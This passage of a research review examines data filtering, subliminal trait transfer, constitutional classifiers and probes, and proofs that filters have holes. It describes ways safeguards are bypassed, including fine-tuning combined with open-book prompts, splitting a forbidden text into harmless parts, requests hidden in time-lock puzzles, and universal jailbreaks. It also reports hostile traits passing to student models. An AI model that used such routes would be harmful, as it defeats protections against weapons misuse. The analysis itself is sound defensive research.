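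All of them depend on a filter, this time for dates, and if later text gets through, the model's knowledge of it can easily be mistaken for foresight. Later text got through in Liu's first attempt. Chinese emperors gave each reign a name, and Liu asked the model to continue a list of these names that ended with the one in use in 1840. The model gave the next one, Xianfeng, which dates from 1851. It could not have worked out that name from earlier text, because the court had not yet chosen it. Liu's sorting program had assigned books to dynasties by the first dynasty name in their opening lines, and it had mistaken the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. After Liu re-dated the corpus, the new model continued the same list with older names.

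Names and dates therefore make good tests for leaks, and talkie fails some of them. Levine and colleagues used a classifier to remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but misdated documents and introductions and footnotes added later still got through. The model can produce the name of the US president in 1936 and a few facts about the Second World War and the division of Germany. The leaked facts don't always affect its answers. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that, when asked about a second world war, the model answered that one was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away".

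A broader check measures how surprising a model finds descriptions of events from different years. Luo and colleagues calculate

$$\text{surprise} = \frac{\text{NLL}}{\ln 2 \times \text{length in bytes}}$$

where NLL is the model's loss, added up over the text. For the vintage models, surprise begins to rise around the cutoff and stays higher afterwards. For Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model that has presumably read about all the events, it stays flat, so later events are not simply harder to predict. Levine and colleagues saw a similar rise in talkie, steepest for events of the 1950s and 1960s.

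An average can hide a few leaks, so Luo and colleagues also asked the models to explain individual events and give the year. Under the stricter marking, the best version of TypewriterLM got 6.2% of events before its cutoff right and 0.1% of those after it (about one in 1,168). The second figure understates the leakage, because a model that recalls only 6.2% of what it was supposed to learn will also fail to recall most of what leaked. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, roughly 1.4% of the later events were in its corpus. The true share could well be higher, since a leaked event probably appears fewer times than a famous old one.

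Two of the leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, were traced to journals and other series. The library catalogue listed each volume under the year its series began, so volumes published decades later were mistaken for old ones.

Liu's audit shows the risk of relying on surprise alone. Liu compared the model's surprise at histories of China with a modern model's, then divided the result for events after 1840 by the result for events up to 1820. The ratio was 1.38, against about 1.00 for modern models, which suggests a real boundary. But when Liu searched the corpus for signs of later writing that the cleaning rules hadn't checked for, he found at least four whole books from after 1840 and a medical classic containing 2,741 notes by an editor of 1924. None of the tests on the model had revealed this later text.

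### Whether any of them reached a later idea

Nobody seems to have properly tested whether a vintage model can rediscover something. Levine and colleagues suggest some test cases from just after talkie's cutoff, including a 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and the 1942 patent for xerography. They also quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asking whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could find general relativity as Einstein did in 1915. They give no results for any of these. Luo and colleagues mention the Einstein question as a use for leak-free models but did not try it on TypewriterLM.

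The closest thing to a result comes from a programming test. Levine and colleagues showed vintage models of several sizes a few example programs in Python, a language created decades after 1930, and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models did far worse than equivalents trained on the web, but slowly improved with size. Every correct solution was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and the model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign, apparently grasping that decoding reverses encoding. But the examples had supplied the language, so the model made a small inference from what it was shown rather than rediscovering programming.

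When a vintage model is asked about a later idea and given no examples, it tends to explain it using older ideas. Liu asked the 1840 model about the "fire-wheel carriage", a nineteenth-century Chinese word for a train, and it answered that the carriage was "so named because it has the force of fire". This is a sensible reading of the word, but it doesn't identify a train. A model in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026), trained on Classical Chinese, explained the internet in terms of manufacturing quotas under the Qing dynasty and Bitcoin in terms of ritual jade. Its answers were grammatically faultless but entirely wrong. These examples are hand-picked, and the second model's corpus has no reliable cutoff, but they show that fluent answers about a missing subject are not evidence that the model has worked it out.

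GPT-1900 comes closest to an attempt at rediscovery. Its developer, Hla, built the 3.29-billion-weight model with physics in mind. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* lists further training on physics texts, then on conversations, and finally "discovery RL", or reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others. It also discloses that the standard version of the base model was trained on some data from after 1900. A second card, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, says that the physics reasoning models are built on a version trained on physics texts from up to 1905. Max Planck introduced the idea that energy comes in fixed portions, called quanta, in 1900, so a model with that training might have read about quanta instead of inferring them. Hla then made a cleaner version to avoid this problem.

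Even with a clean corpus, a model can pick up modern knowledge in later training. Luo and colleagues note that GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers that modern language models had written freely, and such answers can inadvertently include modern physics. In reinforcement learning, if whoever grades the answers knows which theory turned out to be right, the rewards can lead the model to that theory step by step. A convincing test would need a clean corpus, old conversations for instruction training, and a grader that rewards agreement with observations known at the time.

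Such a test would also need a stronger model. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options, so that guessing gives about 25%, Luo and colleagues measured 27.9% for TypewriterLM, 35.6% for talkie and 23.9% for the GPT-1900 base model. Some of that weakness comes from the questions' modern wording and from poor scans of the training text. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, automatic transcriptions of old texts taught a model only 30% as efficiently as human ones. Still, nobody would expect a model at this level to find general relativity, so its failure would reveal little about stronger models. The supply of old text limits how capable these models can become. Levine and colleagues think they could collect more than a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is far behind the models of 2026.

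The alternative is to test capable modern models and disguise the discovery. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms and asks models to reconstruct the solution. This avoids the problem of weak models, but hidden knowledge becomes a problem again, because a model that has read the original paper may recognise the puzzle, much as GPT-3.5 recognised Paris.

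### Whether a new idea needs more than inference

Some researchers doubt that more capability would be enough. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), of Google DeepMind, argues that language models are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at formal proof, but lack a mechanism for abduction, which means inventing a new hypothesis to explain observations. The main example is general relativity. As The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* summarises the argument, Newton's physics fitted nearly every measurement of the time. The one known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an unseen planet. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce, and might also have added a planet. Einstein instead started by imagining what a falling person would feel.

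Zahavy's argument rests on one famous discovery rather than an experiment, and not everyone will accept that a model can't do the equivalent of imagining a fall. Even if Zahavy is right, this limit would do much less to stop a model from working out filtered content than it first appears to, because most of what a safety filter removes is nothing like general relativity. The Decoder reports that Zahavy distinguishes inventing a wholly new cause from choosing the best explanation among known candidates, which models can do. Zahavy also concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. A filter for weapons-related biology leaves the assumptions of biology in place. It often removes a particular application of known principles, along with measurements and practical details that people found by trial and error.

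The argument that a model could derive what was left out is strongest for applications, which may be within reach of a capable model, and weakest for details such as temperatures and concentrations. A model could guess these from general principles, but it could check the guess only with a laboratory test or a document.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can also pass content to a student model through unrelated text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) call this subliminal learning, and it has a different cause from a model inferring what was left out. They instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded every output that contained anything except numbers in the required format. Then they fine-tuned a student, a copy of the original model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named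 the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

Harmful traits passed on in the same way. In another experiment, the teacher was a model that earlier fine-tuning had made hostile. The researchers also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student still gave hostile or harmful replies to nearly 10% of a set of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

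This works only if the teacher and the student share a base model or have very closely matched ones. Number lists from one company's model had no such effect on a student built on another's. The mathematics suggests why. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that both start from, and let $\Delta_T$ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. The student takes one small training step towards the teacher's output on some text, and $J$ describes how that output depends on the weights. With a squared error, the student's weights change by about

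$$\Delta_S = \eta \, J^{\top} J \, \Delta_T$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. It follows that

$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta \, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

so the student moves in the teacher's direction, or at worst sideways, whatever the text is about. If the student started from different weights, the same change would mean something else in its network, and there would be no reason to expect the trait to follow. The calculation covers a single small step, whereas real fine-tuning takes many, but it fits the pattern that Cloud and colleagues found.

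The number lists contain no evidence about owls. They are useful only to a near copy of the teacher, whereas the distances to "City 50337" would help any reader who knows some geography, including a different model. A model that picks up a trait from number lists has therefore not worked anything out. In the experiments on language models, the teacher passed on preferences and dispositions, not a body of facts such as virology.

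Subliminal learning is therefore not much of a threat to a developer who pretrains a model from scratch on filtered human writing. It becomes a threat if the developer later fine-tunes that model on text written by a closely related model that has the unwanted trait. Knowing which model wrote the text would help, but reading it more carefully would not, because the text may contain no sign of the trait.

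## Return through documents and search tools, and the filters meant to stop it

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if somebody puts it in the prompt. For a question $q$ with a document $d$ placed before it, a model with weights $\theta$ gives each possible answer $y$ the probability

$$p_\theta(y \mid d, q)$$

Filtering the training data changes the model's weights but not the documents placed in its prompt. To answer from a document, the model has to find the relevant sentence and repeat or rephrase it. It can learn to do that from text on any subject, so removing virology from the training data doesn't remove that skill. Reading a document doesn't change the weights, so the model loses access to the fact once the document leaves the prompt.

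Using a document this way is much easier than inferring what was left out, because a research paper usually states its findings directly.

### An open-book exam

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well their filtered models could use such a document. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions about 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP makers' collection of biology papers. They asked it for questions that an expert could answer from memory, and that anyone else would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The models took the test "closed-book", with only the question, and "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt.

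When given the abstract, the filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well. Filtering therefore gave little protection on questions of this kind, as expected if the filtered models lacked the facts but could still use them when the text supplied them.

However, the test is easy for the model because somebody has already found the right paper and cut it down to one paragraph, and the correct answer is among the options. A person with a real project would have many papers, some of which leave out steps or contradict each other. A model without background knowledge might be much worse at combining them, and a test with one abstract per question can't measure that.

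### Circuit breaking and the combined attack

To stop the filtered models from using the abstracts, O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking, the method that gave way so much sooner than filtering when they fine-tuned the models. It trains small sets of extra weights, in this case at six layers of the network, with two goals. On harmless text, the model's internal representations should stay as they were. On harmful text, the new representation $M_w(x)$ should have nothing in common with the original $M_0(x)$, which means bringing the cosine similarity

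$$\cos(M_w(x), M_0(x)) = \frac{M_w(x) \cdot M_0(x)}{\lVert M_w(x) \rVert \, \lVert M_0(x) \rVert}$$

to zero. Unlike RMU, which has a single target point, circuit breaking turns each representation at right angles to its old direction, so that later layers can no longer find the information where they learned to look for it.

Circuit breaking also disrupts how a model processes documents in the prompt, because they pass through the same layers as everything else. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when an abstract in the prompt contained the answer. They also held up better than models with filtering alone when the prompt contained 16 sample questions with their answers. The methods complement each other because filtering keeps facts out of the weights, while circuit breaking interferes with reading them in the prompt. The disadvantage is that virologists would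 have little use for a model that cannot understand a virology abstract.

None of these defences withstood fine-tuning combined with an open-book test. Fine-tuning even on unrelated text can undo circuit breaking, and filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in documents it is given. The filtered models' long resistance to fine-tuning doesn't help much here, because the attacker no longer has to teach the model the subject. The combined attack still requires the ability to fine-tune the model, so it is mainly a problem for open-weight models and for companies that let customers fine-tune.

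### When the model does the searching

In the open-book test, the researchers chose the document. An agent, a model that can use tools and carry out a task in many steps, can look for documents itself, so its user doesn't need to know which paper to ask for, or even that a suitable one exists.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes a test of this in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). It asked agents to design plasmids, small rings of DNA used in genetic engineering. In the harder version, the agents had to work out which DNA sequences they needed and find them in online databases without being told where to look. Recent models could do this, but they still struggled to design a whole plasmid, for example because they joined the sequences in the wrong order.

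O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model with a search tool probably gives an attacker little extra help, because the attacker could use the same search tool without the model. Another result from the UK AI Security Institute counts against this. The institute asked people without specialist training to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with those who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, odds 4.7 times as high would mean a success rate of about 54%.

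This is a considerable advantage over searching alone, but a filtered model might not provide it. The models may have helped because they remembered the biology or because they were good at finding and organising what others had written, and filtering could prevent only the first. Giving a filtered and an unfiltered model the same search tool would help to separate these explanations.

A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can even benefit from a filtered model's ability to use information in documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest leaving hazardous biology out of the weights and connecting the model to a database on the subject only when a trusted researcher is using it. Other users would have no access to the database, although they could still paste in their own documents.

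### How Anthropic's classifiers work

Run-time filters can deal with pasted documents and search results because they check the text itself, regardless of whether the model remembered an answer or found it on a web page.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the best-documented example, a system developed at Anthropic. The system starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language for what the model may and may not help with. The rules for chemical weapons allow explaining the properties of household chemicals but not helping somebody acquire restricted ones. Without the permitted categories, the classifier would tend to block anything that mentions chemistry.

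A language model without refusal training then writes questions and answers for every category. The developers translate and paraphrase these, add known types of jailbreak, and have a model invent new ones. They also add harmless conversations collected from contractors. They fine-tune two language models on all of this data as classifiers, one to check the user's prompt and the other to check the answer.

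The second classifier has to work while the chatbot is still writing, since users expect to see the answer appear as it is produced. After each token it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. For an answer of $T$ tokens with the label $y$, training minimises

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{next}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} L_{\text{class}}\big(y,\; p(y = 1 \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{T'})\big)$$

where $y = 1$ means harmful, $L_{\text{class}}$ penalises a wrong estimate after the first $T'$ tokens, and $L_{\text{next}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting text, which keeps the classifier from straying too far from its pretraining. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

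Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for nearly all questions in a domain. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (plausibly about 3,200 to 7,400). Nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail an unprotected model would give, and nobody got more than six in similar detail to that model's. One participant at first seemed to have succeeded, but a programming error had let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the output.

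That early version also refused many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version to block chemical weapons content and tested it automatically on jailbreak attempts kept out of its training. The chatbot refused 14% of these attempts without the classifiers and more than 95% with them. Refusals in ordinary use rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about one request in 260, and running the system took 23.7% more compute. The thousands of hours of human attacks were on the early version and the modest rise in refusals was measured on the later one, though people often quote the two results together as if they described the same version.

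Anthropic introduced the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution, before it had determined whether the model was dangerous enough to need them. They cover a narrow range of content. They are meant to stop the model from guiding somebody through a long series of steps towards a weapon, and do not try to block single facts that are easy to find, such as the chemical formula for sarin. Anthropic expects people to discover new jailbreaks and plans to retrain the classifiers on synthetic examples of each. It acknowledges that the classifiers sometimes block legitimate questions.

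### The 2026 version

People got past the first system with prompts and answers that each looked harmless on their own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded with an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It used 50% more compute than the two separate classifiers, so most of the work went into making it more efficient.

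The first saving came from using two stages. A small classifier checks everything and passes anything suspicious to a larger one. A false alarm at the first stage only leads to a second check, so the small classifier can raise many false alarms as long as it misses very little.

The next step was to replace the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that reads the chatbot's own internal activity. If $\psi_t$ is that activity at token $t$, the probe calculates

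$$p_t = \sigma(w^{\top} \psi_t + b)$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned from examples and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. The chatbot has to compute $\psi_t$ anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. For one open model that Cunningham and colleagues use as an illustration, it would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. A single odd token could set off a false alarm, so they average the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens.

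In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the decision depends on both:

$$z = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

where each $z$ is a score before its conversion into a probability. Combining them works better than combining two separate classifiers, apparently because the probe tends to make different mistakes.

The table compares the four designs. A high-risk jailbreak is one that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. The compute column is scaled so that the older design's extra compute equals 100.

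| Design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Extra compute | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in added compute, which is less than 1% for the final design if the older design in this table added about as much as the 2025 system did. The improvement in refusals depends on which design is the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design already refused only 0.073%, and two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The probe on its own also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers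 did, so the filter may refuse biologists and chemists much more often than the average of one request in 2,000.

The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker than the table suggests, because the counts are so small. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average. If such discoveries happen independently, the chance of finding one or none anyway is

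$$e^{-3.7}(1 + 3.7) \approx 0.12$$

so luck could account for the difference. The designs also protected different chatbots, and the questions and rewards changed along the way. None of the participants, who spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. But the same was true of the two-stage design without the probe, and experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for that one, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

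Getting past a filter can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks of Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. Since guessing would score 25%, the first jailbreak left about 15% of the model's margin over guessing and the second about half. As with jailbreaks of models that have only refusal training, the loss depends on the method, and an attacker may find one that does less damage.

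### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute measures the strength of safeguards by how long its experts take to defeat them. It tested two leading systems, released six months apart, by having experts look for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. They found one for the first system in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second took them more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

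The institute has nevertheless found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, and the jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a comparable model without safeguards. Protection also varies widely. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute, puts the time needed for a jailbreak at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Judging safeguards by the best-defended topic therefore greatly overstates the protection on others. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

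More capable models are not noticeably harder to break. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to attacks ($R^2 = 0.097$). The institute thinks the developer's effort matters more, which is consistent with Anthropic's classifiers focusing narrowly on weapons.

Hours of expert work may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

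### Whether a filter can decide what a text means

Some researchers argue that better engineering can't solve this problem completely. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports a mathematical argument that chatbots with filters "can never be completely safe". How worrying this is depends on the argument's assumptions.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, start with computer programs, since chatbots can write malware. They rely on Rice's theorem, a result from 1953 about what computers can decide. Let $\mathbb{P}$ be the set of behaviours that a developer permits, $\langle M \rangle$ the code of a program $M$, and $L(M)$ what the program does. Unless $\mathbb{P}$ contains every possible behaviour or none, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it belongs to

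$$\{\langle M \rangle : L(M) \in \mathbb{P}\}$$

So no filter can always tell from the code whether a program is malicious.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because it concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory. The theorem also rules out only a filter that judges every program correctly. A cautious filter could still stop the malware by blocking every program it can't show to be safe, though it would block some harmless code too.

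Their argument about text in general instead starts from the fact that any sentence can stand for any other if the writer and the reader share a code. Suppose a filter allows the answer $x$ and forbids $y$. Some reversible rule $g$ turns $y$ into $x$. If the model can apply any rule and the user may know how to reverse it, then $x$ might be an encoded version of $y$, and the filter ought to forbid $x$ too. The same reasoning applies to every other answer the filter allows, so it must forbid everything or allow everything.

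This conclusion assumes that the filter sees only the answer. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the strict result doesn't cover a filter that also uses the prompt, as an exchange classifier does. The argument also treats the possibility of a code as proof of one. A developer who can accept a small risk doesn't need to block a soup recipe because two people might have agreed that it means something else. The assumption that a model can apply any rule accurately was doubtful in 2023, but it has become more realistic now that models can run code.

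The other part of their argument is harder to answer. A forbidden text $w$ often consists of harmless parts $e_1, \ldots, e_n$ and a structure $S$ that says how they fit together:

$$w = S(e_1, \ldots, e_n)$$

A user can ask for the parts in separate conversations, none of which contains enough to trigger a filter that checks one conversation at a time. Even an exchange classifier has this weakness, and Anthropic's decision to let single facts through does not fix it.

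How much this helps an attacker depends on who supplies $S$. Glukhov and colleagues note that a model that can write the letters of the alphabet can, in a sense, provide every forbidden text, but only to somebody who already knows the text. An experienced programmer may well know how the parts of a program fit together. For a biological weapon, knowing the steps and their order is a large part of the expertise that a novice lacks. The danger increases if the model also explains the structure, or if an agent assembles the parts itself. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security, by limiting access and monitoring users over time, rather than expect a better classifier to solve it.

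### Prompts that no faster filter can recognise

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument on the need for a filter to use less computation than the model it protects. A filter that needed as much would double the computation required, and it would be unclear why the developer didn't just use the filter's model instead.

Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. The best-known kind asks for

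$$s = x^{2^t} \bmod N$$

where $N$ is the product of two large prime numbers. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Everyone else, as far as cryptographers know, has to square a number $t$ times in a row, and extra computers don't help because each step needs the result of the one before. In the proof, the harmful request is locked inside such a puzzle, within a prompt that looks ordinary. The model has time to solve it and the filter does not.

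Ball and colleagues prove that for any varied enough source of innocent prompts, there is a model, and a source of harmful prompts for it, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, even much slower filters fail. They also extend the result to some filters that reword prompts instead of blocking them.

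The proof shows that such a model exists, but not that Claude or ChatGPT is one. Ball and colleagues built their model to solve the puzzle and obey what it finds. They concede that its behaviour may look contrived, but point out that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them. In 2016, for example, a flaw that experts had considered a theoretical curiosity allowed thieves to take more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network. This is a good reason not to dismiss the result, but it isn't evidence of how current chatbots behave.

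A filter on the answers might still catch what the prompt filter missed. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem about output filters, which covers even those that use more computation than the model. But it assumes that harm is difficult to recognise from the answer, as with a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. They say an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Instructions for making a known weapon seem closer to the easy case, at least when written in plain language.

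The theorems also apply only to filters outside the model, without access to its weights or internal activity. Cunningham and colleagues' probe reads that activity, so the theorems don't cover it. If a chatbot did unlock a harmful request, the probe could in principle detect it once the chatbot began to act on it, though this isn't guaranteed. Ball and colleagues conclude that a safeguard needs access to the model's internals, which, if anything, supports building more such probes.

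### Worst cases and everyday failure rates

Even where the assumptions hold, a theorem of this kind is about the worst case. Write $F$ for a filter and $H$ for the set of harmful prompts. The theorem establishes that

$$\exists\, x \in H : F \text{ lets } x \text{ through}$$

whereas a developer who wants to know how often the filter will fail needs

$$\Pr_{x \sim A}\,[F \text{ lets } x \text{ through}]$$

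where $A$ describes the harmful prompts that people actually send. The first can be true while the second is one in ten or one in a million. Malware detection is a familiar example. Rice's theorem rules out a perfect detector, and detecting malware is difficult in practice too, but antivirus programs still catch a great deal of it.

The everyday failure rate has to come from experiments like those of Sharma, Cunningham and the UK AI Security Institute. It is less stable than the failure rate of a machine part, because attackers learn. Thousands of failed attempts are weak evidence that the next one will fail if it uses a new method. A universal jailbreak that took an expert 7 hours to find may take the next person a few minutes to copy. After that, the failure rate depends largely on how quickly the developer notices and retrains the classifier.

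## Whether filtering out toxic or forbidden behaviour backfires

When a run-time filter misses something, the user gets the answer an unfiltered model would have given. Some critics of suppression think it can leave a model more likely to produce unwanted content than if the developer had done nothing. One argument is that a model that has never read toxic text can't recognise it and so can't learn to avoid it. Another is that training a model to play a good character makes the opposite character easier to call up. A third is that if a model learns a forbidden behaviour anyway, the prohibition leads it to misbehave more widely.

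### Less toxic output, and less ability to detect it

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained models with 1.5 billion weights on corpora from which they had removed varying amounts of toxic text, such as insults, threats and obscenity. A classifier scored each document's toxicity from 0 to 1, and they removed every document above a threshold, which they varied from 0.95 down to 0.3. They then measured how often each model produced toxic text, and how well it detected toxic text after being fine-tuned to do so.

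The strictest filter removed 39% of the text in C4, a web corpus. The model trained on the remaining text produced 52% less toxic output on average than the unfiltered model, and its detection scores were 5.2% lower. A milder filter, with a threshold of 0.5, reduced toxic output by 35% and detection scores by 1.8%. Most of the drop in detection under the strict filter came from two sets of examples designed to be hard to classify. The score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 on the harder set and from 91.2 to 89.4 on a more ordinary one.

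The smaller corpus probably doesn't explain the drop in toxicity detection, because a filter for low-quality writing removed even more of C4 (54%) and slightly improved detection. Removing the 8% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores produced the best detector, but that model also generated more toxic text than the unfiltered one.

The filter worked as intended, since the filtered models were less toxic than the otherwise identical unfiltered model. The side effect matters mainly if the developer wants the model to moderate other people's posts or plans to rely on its judgments of toxicity in later training.

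### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether this later training works better on a model already trained on toxic text. They trained a series of small Olmo-1B models on the same 20 billion tokens of C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts' share of the corpus ranged from 0% to 25%.

They expected this to help because of how models store concepts. A model represents more concepts than its internal activity has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts have to overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, with length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

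$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Overlap is a problem for steering, a method that shifts the model's activity $h$ away from an unwanted concept while it writes. In simplified form, steering replaces $h$ with $h - \alpha v_i$, where $\alpha$ is the strength. This changes the amount of another concept $j$ by

$$(h - \alpha v_i) \cdot v_j - h \cdot v_j = -\alpha \, (v_i \cdot v_j)$$

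If toxicity and another concept have an overlap of 0.8, reducing toxicity by 10 units also shifts the other concept by 8. In a toy network, sequences that were rare in the training data had more entangled directions, and the entanglement shrank as the researchers added examples.

Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. In Olmo-1B, linear probes on these heads detected toxicity about one percentage point more accurately, on average, in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one. This gain is small, but more heads reached high accuracy, which matters because steering acts only on the 30 best.

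The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text, which did best under steering. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100. The Toxigen prompts concern minorities and other groups. The remaining prompts are unfinished sentences from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a collection meant to provoke toxic continuations. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, and a higher loss means a less capable model.

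| Treatment | Toxigen, clean → 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean → 10% 4chan | Loss, clean → 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 → 49.5 | 31.2 → 46.1 | 2.60 → 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 → 29.1 | 31.0 → 24.8 | 2.62 → 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 → 16.3 | 24.8 → 20.1 | 2.63 → 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 → 8.2 | 20.4 → 14.3 | 2.72 → 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 → 2.6 | 13.3 → 7.1 | 2.88 → 3.23 |
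| Ordinary fine-tuning | 39.3 → 37.6 | 28.0 → 25.8 | 2.68 → 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 → 27.5 | 29.7 → 13.0 | 2.71 → 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was clearly more toxic than the clean model, but with any of the treatments it was less toxic. Preference training gave the most impressive result, because toxicity fell a good deal further at almost the same loss.

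The same steering strength damaged the 4chan model more than the clean one, which makes the steering results less clear. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one led to similar losses, 2.85 and 2.88. At those settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The extra damage is also hard to reconcile with the entanglement explanation, which predicts that steering should disturb the 4chan model's other abilities less.

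Li and colleagues also tried 200 automated jailbreaks. Under strong steering, 38.5% worked on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean one, a difference of 15 prompts that could easily be due to chance. Without steering, about 80% worked on both.

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers might accept a more toxic base model in exchange for better behaviour after steering. The trade looks worse for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the steering and use the more toxic base model.

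### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to teach a model about harmful material without training it on the original text. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on different selections of those pages. All the models then received similar safety training, followed by fine-tuning on school mathematics, which tends to weaken the effects of safety training. Finally, the researchers measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

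A model pretrained on raw web text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests. Pretraining on only the safest pages raised this to 43.8%, so filtering backfired at least slightly. Maini and colleagues think the model trained on the safest pages never learned how to respond to harmful material because it had never seen any. But those pages also cover a narrower range of subjects, which may account for part of the five-point increase.

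They then added rewritten versions of the moderately harmful pages. For example, a page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. This reduced compliance to 33.6%. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests reduced it to 25.1%, and adding essays on the ethics of such requests reduced it to 20.0%. They then put a warning tag in the harmful passages during pretraining, which helps the model separate them from safe text and lets the developer steer its answers away from anything likely to produce the tag. This reduced compliance to about 8%.

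Maini and colleagues agree with Li and colleagues that a model benefits from learning about harmful content, but they got most of their improvement without adding more abuse in its original form. Their results are evidence against deleting harmful text without replacing it, but they give little support for training on 4chan.

### Why a filtered model could learn to refuse medical questions

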